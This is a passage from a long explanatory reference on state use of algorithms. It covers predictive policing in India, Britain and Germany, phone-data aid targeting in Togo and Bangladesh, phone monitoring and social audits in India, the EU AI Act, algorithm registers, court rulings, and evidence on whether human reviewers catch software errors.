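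In 2023 the magazine Wired revealed that Geolitica, formerly PredPol, would close at the end of the year. SoundThinking, another police technology company, hired its engineers and took over its customers. SoundThinking said it had not bought any crime-prediction code, but it already had its own patrol system and had acquired HunchLab in 2018. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) concludes that there are still too few studies to say whether such systems reduce crime.

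### How calls become dots on Delhi's crime map

In 2015 the Delhi police and a data institute of India's space agency began developing the Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System, or CMAPS. It was designed to map crime in real time for every police station in the city, and to analyse suspects and patterns of behaviour. *Tracing The Rise of Predictive Policing in India*, by the digital rights group SFLC.in, lists the system's inputs as emergency calls, the national police database and older crime maps.

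The best evidence on those inputs comes from Shivangi Narayan and Vidushi Marda, who studied the police unit that mapped crime by hand. Its maps were to form the basis for CMAPS. They examined how the data was produced but did not test the system's predictions.

Whether a crime appears on the map depends on several people. Someone must call the police. The call-taker decides whether the call is serious and what type of crime it describes, then looks up the address. Officers at the scene may register a formal complaint or persuade people to drop the matter. Narayan writes in The Polis Project's *Predictive policing and the construction of the criminal* that the address database is poor, which particularly affects people in temporary settlements. Police also sometimes refuse to register sexual harassment complaints because they blame the woman.

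These distortions can offset each other. Call-takers told Narayan that "posh areas" don't call the emergency number and only poor ones do, which would put more dots on the map in poor areas. But Marda said in Analytics India Magazine's *In Conversation With Vidushi Marda, Senior Programme Officer at ARTICLE-19* that staff take calls from poorer people less seriously, which would remove some. Suppose 100 crimes happen in each of two areas. If people in the poorer area report 60 and the police log half of those, the map shows 30. If people in the richer area report 30 and the police log them all, the map also shows 30. The map looks fair even though the police ignored 30 reports from the poorer area and none from the richer one.

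Both researchers conclude that such systems over-police vulnerable groups. Their interviews support this as a serious risk, but without counts of calls and complaints by area, the researchers can't show how wrong the map is, or in which direction. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy also reports that Delhi's police stations and cameras are unevenly spread, which is likely to put some groups under more surveillance than others.

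A more accurate map might not have changed much. An officer told Narayan that "Muslim areas" were responsible for crime. When she pointed out that those areas looked free of crime on the maps, he said the residents went to richer places to steal. Officers took maps as proof when they fit their beliefs and dismissed the others as exceptions. Marda therefore thinks police should abandon prediction rather than try to repair the data.

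### Newer programmes in India and Britain

Indian police have since bought much more technology. SFLC.in describes drones on patrol in Rourkela, cameras that read number plates, and video software in several cities that raises an alert for loitering or unusual movement. It calls all of this predictive policing, although much of it detects what is already happening. Detection is faster to test, because an operator can check an alert about a crowd within minutes, while a forecast has to be compared with crimes over the following weeks.

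The results so far are poor. According to research cited by SFLC.in, most alerts from the government's Safe City project, which was supposed to protect women, were false, and they overwhelmed the control rooms. At the Rath Yatra festival in Odisha, an AI-enabled control centre failed to detect a stampede that killed three people. Investigators found that only 123 of its 275 cameras were working.

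Indian authorities have often refused information requests about these systems, citing commercial confidentiality or blanket exemptions. India's 2023 data protection law also lets the government exempt its own agencies on grounds of public order. Some challenges have reached the courts, including a case against Telangana over police facial recognition brought by SQ Masood, who also contested the state's ration-card cancellations. Telangana's ration software began as a police profiling tool.

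British police have also continued to use predictive tools. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that almost three quarters of British forces had used them in some form. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a knife-crime model used by West Midlands Police as a current example, and warns of an uneven increase in stop and search. In August 2025 the government announced a plan for an AI crime map of England and Wales, which it wants running by 2030.

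West Midlands also provides one of the better examples of oversight before launch. The force helped develop a model, with Home Office funding, to predict who would commit serious violence with a knife or gun. Early tests suggested it was up to 75% accurate. In 2020 the developers found a mistake in how they had prepared the data, and when they corrected it, accuracy fell below 20%. The police never used the model. The public learned of the mistake because the force has an ethics committee that publishes its papers.

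### Germany's ruling and the European ban

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on police data analysis in February 2023, in a case coordinated by a civil liberties group. Police in the state of Hesse used software from the American company Palantir to search across their databases and find links between people. Hamburg had passed a law allowing similar analysis but had not yet used it.

The judges held that combining data collected for different purposes can reveal new things about a person, so it is a further intrusion on the right to control one's personal data, in addition to the original collection. Police files also include witnesses, victims and people who merely reported a crime, so a search can draw in many people who have done nothing wrong. The judges allowed such analysis but required stronger grounds for more intrusive searches. They found that the laws in Hesse and Hamburg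 let police run these searches to prevent future crimes without evidence of a sufficiently specific danger. They struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to change its law, which Hesse did while keeping the software.

The European Union's AI Act has banned one form of predictive policing since February 2025. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits AI systems that rely solely on profiling, or on a person's personality traits and characteristics, to assess or predict the risk that the person will commit a crime. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban exempts software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity.

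The ban would not have stopped PredPol, because it covers predictions about people, and PredPol made predictions about places. A system like Chicago's is a harder case. Scoring everyone with a recent arrest, without suspecting them of anything in particular, looks like what the ban is meant to prevent. But the police could argue that past arrests are verifiable facts, or that an officer's judgement played a part, so the score did not rest "solely" on profiling. They could also say that the list was meant to find likely victims, whom the ban doesn't mention. Systems outside the ban may still count as high-risk, which brings other duties under the Act.

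The word "solely" weakens the ban. Chicago's rules already described the score as only one of several factors in a referral, and officials in Telangana could overrule the software but seldom did. A court that applies the ban will have to examine how often officers depart from a score, which it can do only if the police keep a record.

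## Reaching people who were missed in Togo and Telangana

In 2020 the government of Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, used machine learning on phone records to look for the poorest people in rural areas. It did this to decide whom to pay through its emergency cash programme, Novissi ("solidarity" in Ewé). Telangana, the state where record-matching software caused some families to wrongly lose their ration cards, used a much simpler method in 2018. A call centre phoned farmers to ask whether a government payment had reached them.

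### How Novissi chose whom to pay

Covid lockdowns stopped many Togolese from working in spring 2020. More than half the population was already below the international poverty line. The government had no register showing who was poor, and the last census, from 2011, did not record wealth. But the government did have a voter register from late 2019 that listed people's home area and occupation.

Novissi began that April with informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, such as hairdressers and taxi drivers. They registered by dialling a code on any mobile phone and received about $20 a month as mobile money. The programme paid roughly 510,000 people in this phase. Selecting informal workers made sense for a lockdown, but it was a poor way to identify the poorest people. A nationwide programme that used the same rule would have missed 76% of them, compared with 71% for a lottery, according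 to *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022).

That autumn the government and GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash, extended Novissi to the rural poor. Aiken and her co-authors designed the selection, so they were evaluating their own method. It had five steps:

1. Choosing places. A model estimated wealth from satellite images for squares 2.4 kilometres wide. The researchers averaged these estimates for each canton, Togo's smallest administrative unit, and the government took the 100 poorest of 397.
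2. Surveying a sample. Interviewers phoned 8,915 people who seemed to live in those cantons and asked about their households and possessions. A proxy means test, which is a formula that estimates consumption from such answers, gave each person a figure in dollars a day. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use these tests to allocate benefits, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026).
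3. Training the model. The researchers matched the survey answers to phone records, which they had condensed into about 1,000 statistics per person, such as the number of contacts and the pattern of night-time calls. The model learned which patterns went with low consumption.
4. Setting a cut-off. The model then estimated consumption for every other subscriber. The budget covered 29% of those who registered, so the programme paid the people with the lowest estimates.
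5. Paying. The money arrived on the recipient's phone, and nobody had to visit an office.

### How many of the poorest it found

The table gives the exclusion error, the share of the poorest 29% who would get nothing, for each way of choosing recipients. The first column covers the rural programme that Togo ran, and the second covers a simulated national one. Both columns leave out people without a phone.

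| Way of choosing recipients | 100 poorest cantons | Whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Means test using a full register | no data | 37% |

Compared with the two geographic options the government had considered, the phone method cut exclusion errors by between 4% (from 52% to 50%) and 21% (from 67% to 53%). A full social registry would have done better. In the national simulation, the phone method made 9% more exclusion errors than a registry of household assets and 35% more than a means test. But Togo had no such registry, and the simulated means test was a best case because the researchers built and tested it on the same survey.

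In the programme that ran, the model identified 47 of every 100 people in the poorest 29%, compared with 39 for the better geographic option. That is a real gain, though the model still missed more than half. Because the number of payments was fixed, each payment to somebody outside the poorest 29% meant one fewer for somebody in that group. Most of the people wrongly included were probably still poor, since about three quarters of those surveyed fell below the poverty line of $1.90 a day.

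Farm workers are Togo's poorest occupational group, and the voter register already listed occupations. As the row for farm workers shows, paying them first would have come within six percentage points of the model in the rural programme and beaten it nationally, without using anyone's phone records. The government didn't consider this rule, although an official could have explained it in one sentence.

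The rural figures also depend on a weak measure of poverty. The survey didn't measure consumption, so "poorest" there means poorest according to the means test, which explains only about 48% of the variation in consumption nationally. A version built for rural areas explained 17%. The test also used people's prefecture as an input, and Aiken and colleagues note that this makes selection by prefecture look more accurate than it is. It presumably does the same for the phone model, because the places people called from were among that model's most important inputs.

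### The people the model never scored

Most exclusion happened before the model scored anyone. Only about 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. If the poorest people registered at the same rate as everyone else, even a perfect model could have reached only about 30% of them. The actual model identified 61% of the poorest registrants, which lowers the share reached to about 18%. That share may have been lower still, because 27% of registrations came from SIM cards with no recent activity to score.

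Not having a phone was another barrier, particularly for women. In the 2018–19 national survey, 71% of rural men had a phone but only 33% of rural women did. Relatives could register on a shared phone if each had a SIM card and a voter number, which will have helped some people. Households that gave the survey no phone number were also poorer, living on $1.75 per person a day compared with $2.56 for the rest.

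The researchers found that the model was not systematically more likely to wrongly exclude women than men. But they tested this only on heads of household with active phones, so the test couldn't detect the exclusion of women without phones. Those women couldn't have received mobile money however the government had chosen recipients.

### Consent, gaming and old data

Survey participants agreed to let the researchers link their answers to their phone records. The model then scored more than five million subscribers, most of whom had never taken part in a survey. The records show whom a person called, when, and through which mast, so they reveal much about that person's movements and friendships. The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes but accept that it is often still possible to identify some people in such data.

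Some methods expose less personal data. In a later project in Bangladesh, phone companies ran the researchers' code themselves and released only summary statistics, and only for households that had consented. *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy* (2024) uses Novissi data to test adding random noise so that outsiders can learn little about any one person. More noise protects people better but makes poverty estimates less accurate.

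People could also try to game the system. The researchers tested a simple rule of paying whoever spent least on calls and texts. It missed 68% of the poorest, and anyone who worked it out could qualify by using their phone less. A model with a thousand inputs is harder to game because hardly anybody can tell how to qualify. For the same reason, a rejected applicant can't tell what counted against her or argue that it was wrong. That may be tolerable for a few months of emergency cash, but it would be much harder to defend in a permanent benefit, where people would also have time to learn which habits help them qualify.

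The predictions also go out of date quickly. When the model or phone records were about 18 months old, the share of payments going to the right people fell by 10 to 14%, which erased most of the gain over geographic selection. About a fifth of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network a year earlier. Togo's model worked as well as it did because the survey finished just before payments began, so a government that wants to use this method in the next crisis has to be ready to run a new survey first.

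### What later studies found

In a randomised trial of Novissi, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023) found that people who received cash reported better food security and mental health than people who had not received it. The researchers could not detect these effects in phone data. They think phone use is a poor guide to short-term changes in a rural population where nearly everyone is similarly poor to begin with.

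A comparison of four countries supports this. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations between predicted and actual household assets ranging from 0.20 in rural Afghanistan to 0.59 in Togo. For food security, the correlation was never above 0.17. This is a serious limitation for emergency aid, because a model like Novissi's can identify people who were poor before a crisis but will mostly miss those whom the crisis has left hungry.

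Accuracy also fell when the researchers looked only at rural or only at urban people. This can be consistent with the 2022 paper's conclusion that phone data help most in uniform populations. When everyone is similarly poor, the phone model gets worse, but choosing by district gets worse faster, so the model's lead grows.

The most useful test so far took place in southern Bangladesh. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared phone data with a means test and with village meetings, at which 12 to 25 residents ranked their neighbours, as ways to find the poorest 21% of households. The last column gives each method's score for the benefit from a $5 million programme after subtracting the cost of selection. A dollar counts for more if it goes to a poorer household, and perfect, free selection would score 100%.

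| Method | Poorest households found | Cost per extra household screened | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means test | 52% | $1.25 | 58.5% |
| Phone data | 32% | almost nothing | 45.1% |
| Village ranking | 26% | $2.33 | 38.8% |
| Lottery | 21% | not given | 32.6% |

The means test did much better in Bangladesh, although it left slightly less money for each recipient ($229 instead of $236). In Togo, the same calculation put phone data slightly ahead, at 68.1% to 65.7%. Visiting households cost more there, at an estimated $4 each, and the programme had to screen twice as many on a similar budget. But the Togo data omit households without a matching phone number, while the Bangladesh analysis includes them and ranks them last. Including them in the Togo figures might eliminate phone data's 2.4-point lead.

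Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone data would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, mainly those that must screen many people with little money per person. The 30% figure presumably relies on the Togo results, so it is probably optimistic.

The village meetings may also have done better than the table suggests. They were more likely than the means test or the phone model to choose widows and widowers. Some of those choices count as errors when need is measured by consumption. But the neighbours may have known about hardships that a consumption survey doesn't record, or they may have thought a widow had a stronger claim than a slightly poorer couple. A government that scores every method by consumption gives no weight to either reason.

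### Phoning farmers in Telangana

In May 2018 Telangana began paying landowning farmers Rs 4,000 an acre each season for seed, fertiliser and other costs. The state had no bank details for its 5.7 million farmers, so officials handed out cheques at a single meeting in each village. A farmer who missed the meeting had to visit a sub-district office and get signatures from two officials.

A random draw selected 122 of the 498 agricultural officers running the handout. Six days before the first meetings, the state's agriculture commissioner told these officers by video that a call centre would phone at least 100 of their farmers. Callers would ask whether and when the cheque had arrived and whether anyone had demanded a bribe, and the officers and their superiors would see the results. The other officers were not part of the scheme and got no such message. *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery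 Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) then used bank records to see which cheques farmers had cashed, so its results also cover farmers without phones.

| Farmers who cashed their cheque | Other areas | Gain in monitored areas |
|---|---|---|
| Before the monsoon, when they needed it | 69% | 2.4 percentage points |
| At any time | 83% | 1.3 percentage points |

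The number of farmers who never got their money fell by 7.8%, or about 17,800 people. Together they received roughly $1 million. The calls cost $36,000, or 3.6 cents for each extra dollar delivered. For comparison, Mexico's well-run Progresa programme spent about 8.9 cents on administration for every dollar it paid out.

The gain was cheap but small. More than nine in ten of the farmers who would have missed out still did. The gain might have been larger if more officers had known about the monitoring, since only 28% of monitored officers in a later survey were sure that it covered their area. By the time the call centre's reports arrived in July, farmers had cashed 95% of the cheques they would ever cash, so officers seem to have worked harder because they expected somebody to check. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a government could achieve by acting on the reports.

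On-time payment improved by about the same amount for farmers with and without a listed phone number, despite a worry that officers would favour the roughly 61% who had one because nobody could call the rest. Among farmers without a number, the share who were ever paid rose by an estimated 0.9 percentage points, which is too imprecise to rule out no gain. Owners of the smallest plots gained more than average, at 2.2 points. The scheme itself did less for the poor, since it paid by the acre and gave nothing to people who owned no land.

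Calling people also reaches those who would never complain. Muralidharan and colleagues note that India's ration system, which serves hundreds of millions of people, registered only 8,292 complaints between 2012 and 2016. It is also harder for officials to manipulate a farmer's answer than a figure their own office produces. Supervisors of food centres, for example, raised the verified share by deleting names.

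The method has limits for judging staff. In 31% of the pairs of officers the researchers compared, the ranking based on calls differed from the ranking based on bank records, mostly because there were too few calls per area. A manager can use such data to decide which officers to push, but should not dismiss anyone on the strength of it. If the calls are repeated every season, officers may also find ways to influence the answers. A call centre that works from the current list of recipients will never ring people the state has removed from it.

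### Reading the records aloud

India has an older way of asking people what they received, called a social audit. Auditors take a scheme's official records to a village, check them with the people named in them, and read them out at a public meeting. A worker might learn that the records show her being paid for 40 days when she worked 20, and that somebody else kept the difference. The practice grew out of campaigns by the MKSS, a workers' and farmers' organisation in Rajasthan. The law behind India's rural jobs programme made social audits compulsory, and the 2013 food security law calls for them at ration shops too.

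Most states did little to audit the jobs programme. *Strengthening Public Accountability* describes the majority of audits as sporadic, one-time events with little or no follow-up. Andhra Pradesh was the exception. It set up a dedicated body that carried out six rounds of audits from 2006 across more than 21,000 village councils, according to *Spectators or Participants* (Aiyar and Kapoor Mehta, 2019).

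Even there, repeated audits did not deter wrongdoing overall. Afridi and Iversen (2014), in *Social Audits and MGNREGA Delivery*, followed the state's audit reports over several rounds. The audits were good at finding irregularities, and villagers seemed to get better at taking part. But the effect on employment was too small to distinguish from zero, the amount stolen per wage irregularity fell only modestly, and irregularities over materials increased. One tally put the programme money recovered at just Rs 20 million.

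The shift from wages to materials makes sense because a worker notices when her own pay is missing and has a reason to speak up. If an official bills the state for cement that never arrived, no single villager loses money, and few could tell from a ledger how much cement a road needs. Some of the increase may only reflect auditors getting better at spotting false bills, since the study could count only what the audits found. Afridi and Iversen nonetheless interpret the pattern as officials switching to theft that was harder to detect.

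Officers in Telangana responded to a few phone calls with no formal penalty attached, while public exposure did not deter officials in Andhra Pradesh, probably because the two schemes had different problems. Only 2% of the farmers reached by phone in Telangana reported paying a bribe, so the officers mostly needed to make a little more effort. An official who is stealing has to give up income to improve, and will probably not do so just to get a better report.

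Social audits can still reveal problems that calls to recipients can't. Anyone in the village can come to the meeting, including a person whose name has disappeared from the list, and she can challenge the records there. But she may have to accuse a local official in front of her neighbours, and under the system Afridi and Iversen studied, she had little assurance of getting her money back. They recommend deadlines for acting on each finding, named officials responsible for the follow-up, and punishment for those who stole.

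## Rules for registering, assessing and explaining state algorithms

Social audits and phone calls show what happened to people after a decision. Canada, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the European Union have rules about the software itself. India has no rules specific to algorithms, though its data protection and information laws cover some of the same issues. The table groups the duties by when they apply.

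| Rules | Before launch | During use | After a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Impact questionnaire, peer review | Notice, monitoring, human decisions at higher levels | Explanation, information about appeals |
| Dutch and UK registers | Little | Public description of the system | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Testing, documentation, impact assessment | Logs, human oversight | Explanation |
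| Indian law | Nothing specific to algorithms | Duty to keep data accurate, still being phased in | Information requests, courts |

No published study appears to have evaluated whether any of these rules reduced the number of wrong decisions. Existing research is about the paperwork or how well people supervise software.

### How Canada's questionnaire sets a level

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since 2020. It applies to systems that make or support decisions affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers systems that follow simple rules as well as trained models, so it would have applied to a calculation like Robodebt's.

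Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an impact assessment and publish the results before a system goes live. The assessment is an online questionnaire with weighted questions about the system's design, data and effects. A decision that lasts longer or is harder to reverse scores higher. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, sets one of four levels, and these are the main duties at each:

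| | Level 1 (up to 25%) | Level 2 (26–50%) | Level 3 (51–75%) | Level 4 (76% and over) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts who review the system | None | At least one | At least one | Normally two |
| Who makes the final decision | Software can | Software can | A person | A person |
| Explanation of a refusal | General information | At least on request | With the decision | With the decision |
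| Who approves the launch | No special approval | No special approval | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Suppose a system for checking benefit claims has a risk score of 58%. This puts it at Level 3, where a person must make every final decision. But the questionnaire also covers safeguards, and a department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points has its risk score reduced by 15%. The score falls to about 49%, which is Level 2, where the system may refuse claims without a person making the final decision. Consulting colleagues and documenting the data can earn safeguard points, though neither shows that the system makes fewer mistakes.

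Departments answer the assessment questions themselves, so they have a reason to rate their own systems favourably. Publishing the answers is a partial check because outsiders can dispute them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed peer review, explanations and the timing of publication among the problems to fix. These findings help improve the rules, but they don't show whether fewer people were wrongly refused.

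### The EU AI Act's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if a public authority uses it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, stop or reclaim them. Many police tools are also high-risk. But the Act's definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by people. This would probably exclude Robodebt's averaging and the Dutch rule that turned a missing €500 into a €10,000 debt. The Act's biometric category also excludes checks that only confirm someone's identity, like the fingerprint scan at a ration shop.

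The developer of a high-risk system must test its accuracy, examine its training data, document how it works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. For most benefit systems, the developer certifies its own compliance. The agency using the system must assign trained staff to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell people that the system helps make decisions about them.

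Article 27 also requires a public body to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The body must describe who will be affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and how people can complain. It sends the results to a regulator and enters a summary in an EU database.

How useful this will be depends on how seriously agencies take it. Dutch agencies already carry out a similar human rights assessment, but a 2025 evaluation found that its depth varied greatly, according to the Dutch government's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026). Even a careful assessment can miss a lot. Amsterdam carried one out for Smart Check, and the model was still biased in its live pilot.

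The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these duties because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. These are the dates as amended:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the bans, including the one on some predictions of individual crime |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including the right to an explanation |
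| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for benefits and policing, including Article 27 |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for public authorities' older systems |

A system counts as older if it was in use before December 2027 and its design hasn't changed significantly since. A welfare office that installs its software just before the deadline could therefore gain two years and eight months.

When a decision based on a high-risk AI system seriously affects someone, Article 86 gives them the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules defining high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so probably no one can use it yet.

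Denmark illustrates what the Act might change. Amnesty International spent more than two years investigating the Danish welfare agency's fraud models, one of which looks for "atypical" living arrangements among people who claim benefits as single. According to GIJN's *How We Did It*, the agency refused a joint audit and said that it held no demographic data on the people it scored and that it overwrote its past high-risk classifications. Nobody can test the models for discrimination without those records.

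The duty to keep logs should make overwriting harder. The 2026 amendment also lets agencies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to look for bias. But under the new article, this permission does not oblige them to look, so an agency can still choose not to check.

### What the registers contain

The Dutch Algorithm Register, where Amsterdam had described Smart Check, had 1,450 entries on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 the previous July, according to its *Dashboard* (2026). Only 41 entries were for high-risk AI systems, and 653 were for other "impactful" algorithms. The remaining entries, more than half of the total, included tools that black out personal details in documents before publication. About 140 of the 342 municipalities had no entries. Some of these are small and may have little to register, but Maastricht and Zwolle also had none.

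No law makes registration compulsory. In June 2025 the tax authority, which had run the childcare benefit checks, had 84 impactful algorithms but only 35 published entries, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de minister en de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2025). Some public bodies don't know which algorithms they have. Bits of Freedom's *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* (2025) found poor inventories in the ten largest municipalities and called for mandatory registration.

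Central government has promised that by the end of 2026 it will register the tools it uses to select people for checks, though it may withhold selection criteria that fraudsters could exploit. It hasn't decided whether to tell people individually when such a tool contributed to a decision about them. Telling them would probably help them more than the register, because people who don't know that software flagged them have no reason to search the register.

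The British equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Government policy makes it mandatory for departments and for public bodies that deal directly with the public. There were 125 records by April 2026, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes records ranging from a tool for choosing which vehicle-testing garages to inspect to the supercomputer behind the weather forecast. The government met its target of publishing a record for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025, but the target did not cover tools they had missed or those of their associated public bodies.

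There seems to be no documented case in either country of a register entry leading to the correction of a wrong decision. Entries describe a system in general, usually without error rates for different groups, and they can go out of date, as Smart Check's did. In Britain, an information request revealed more. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that campaigners had obtained an internal analysis of a model for vetting claims for advance benefit payments. The analysis showed disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

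Registers may still do some good inside government. *Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) found that having to publish may discipline organisations, although they choose what to disclose, and watchdogs and oversight bodies do not currently find the registers useful. Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, on Nieuwenhuizen's dissertation, reports that organisations often improve their processes when they have to show how they use algorithms. This is plausible, because someone has to find out what the software does before writing an entry. In *Working in the open*, Britain's Government Digital Service says it studied in March 2026 whether its records increase public understanding and trust. Whether the records expose errors is a separate question, which matters more to people whom a system has wronged.

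### The SyRI judgment and the right to an explanation

Courts can require more of agencies than an entry in a register. SyRI (System Risk Indication) let Dutch agencies combine up to 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing and debts, to find people worth investigating for fraud. Agencies used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups and a trade union sued, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

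The judges accepted that fighting welfare fraud was a legitimate aim and that new technology could help. But the state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour. The court therefore could not check the state's claim that SyRI was a simple system, or rule out that it singled out poor people and immigrants. The law also did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had marked them as a risk. The judges held that the law had too few safeguards to justify such an intrusion, but they did not find that SyRI had discriminated.

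The Dutch court counted this gap in the evidence against the state, whereas India's Supreme Court had accepted the government's assurance in the 2018 Aadhaar case. The Dutch approach is better when the state holds the missing evidence, because accepting assurances lets a government protect a system by keeping it secret. The Dutch government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

Two later rulings by the EU's Court of Justice concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, a German credit agency argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. An organisation therefore can't avoid the law merely by having an employee approve what the score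 suggests.

The other case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, began when a phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the company had used the customer's data to reach the result. Handing over a formula isn't enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. That would mean telling the invented Amsterdam applicant that she wouldn't have been flagged without her several addresses. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see, whereas Telangana and Haryana refused to release their code.

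Both rulings concern private companies. The GDPR binds public bodies too, but national laws can authorise them to make automated decisions if there are safeguards, and police work comes under separate rules. It is also unsettled whether a flag that only starts an investigation affects a person enough for the GDPR's limits on automated decisions to apply. No study shows how often people have used these rights to get a government decision corrected.

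### What Indian law offers

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets the government exempt state agencies on grounds such as security or public order. The rules are loose even for agencies that aren't exempt, which can process data for benefits, certificates and licences without asking for fresh consent. The rights to see and correct personal data mostly apply to data that people consented to share, so it is unclear whether a family in Telangana could use these rights to obtain the vehicle record that caused it to lose a ration card.

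The Act requires an organisation to keep data accurate if it will use the data to make a decision about someone. This could help people like Dhuli Chand, whom Haryana's database listed as dead, but the government is phasing in the Act's main duties under rules it issued in November 2025. The Act gives no right to an explanation of an automated decision.

The government's AI governance guidelines, also from November 2025, are voluntary. They set out seven principles, including accountability and "innovation over restraint", and propose a database of AI incidents and better ways to complain. They mostly rely on existing law and don't require a ration office to assess, register or explain its software.

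The Right to Information Act of 2005 has achieved more than either. Since 2021, workers on India's rural jobs programme have had to appear in two geotagged photographs a day to be paid. Chakradhar Buddha of LibTech India, a group that studies welfare technology, asked officials whether they had piloted the attendance app. The officials said they hadn't, then ran a pilot at a single worksite in Rajasthan, Rebelo reports. In Haryana, Kumar Sambhav's team obtained hundreds of thousands of names and addresses of rejected beneficiaries. The reporters couldn't visit everyone on the list, so they looked for names that also appeared in local news and court petitions.

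The data protection law has made it easier for officials to refuse requests for such lists. Previously, they could withhold personal information if it had no connection with public activity or if releasing it would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy, unless a larger public interest justified disclosure. Since November 2025, the exemption has covered all personal information. Another clause still allows disclosure when the public interest outweighs the harm, but an applicant has to persuade an official to apply it.

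Privacy is a reasonable concern, since a list of rejected applicants shows neighbours who is poor. But researchers checked Jharkhand's claims about fake ration cards by looking for the households, which they could not have done with totals alone. A state could protect privacy by giving names only to approved researchers, but the new exemption doesn't require it to offer any such access.

### Whether a human reviewer catches the mistake

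Canada's higher levels, the AI Act and the GDPR all rely on a person who can overrule the software. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require. Requiring a reviewer can then make matters worse, because it reassures the public about a poor system and lets the agency and the vendor blame the reviewer for the system's errors.

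Some of the evidence comes from Green's experiments with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In 2019 they asked several hundred people online to predict whether real American defendants, if released before trial, would be arrested again or miss their court date. Seeing a risk score improved people's predictions, but they were still less accurate than the score alone. People couldn't tell when the score was wrong, and it influenced them differently depending on whether a defendant was Black or white. In a later experiment, seeing a score led people to give risk more weight when deciding whom to release.

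These participants weren't judges, and they saw only a short description of each defendant. The best contrary evidence comes from staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overruling it needed a supervisor's approval. A 2022 study of the same office by Cheng and colleagues estimated that relying on the score alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9%.

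The two sets of results are compatible. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 analysis and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. But the combination tended to do better than either when people alone were more accurate than the AI. Green and Chen's participants had little information that the score didn't already use, whereas the staff in Allegheny County knew what the caller had said and could read the family's records.

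Human review is therefore most promising where reviewers have information that the software lacks. Anganwadi workers usually have such information, but officials in Telangana who skipped the home visit did not. Reviewers also need time and protection from blame, which West Bengal's booth-level officers lacked.

The rate at which staff overrule the software can mislead, though agencies sometimes cite it as proof that oversight works. Of the 92,500 flagged people in the example at the start of this reference, 47,500 were eligible. If reviewers cleared a fifth of the list at random, they would clear 9,500 eligible people and 9,000 ineligible ones. The overrule rate would be 20%, but 51% of the people still on the list would be eligible, the same share as before.

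Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then to seek democratic approval. To help show that oversight works, an office could, with little effort, mix some flags it knows to be wrong into its reviewers' ordinary work and count how many they clear. Neither Canada's directive nor the AI Act requires such a test.
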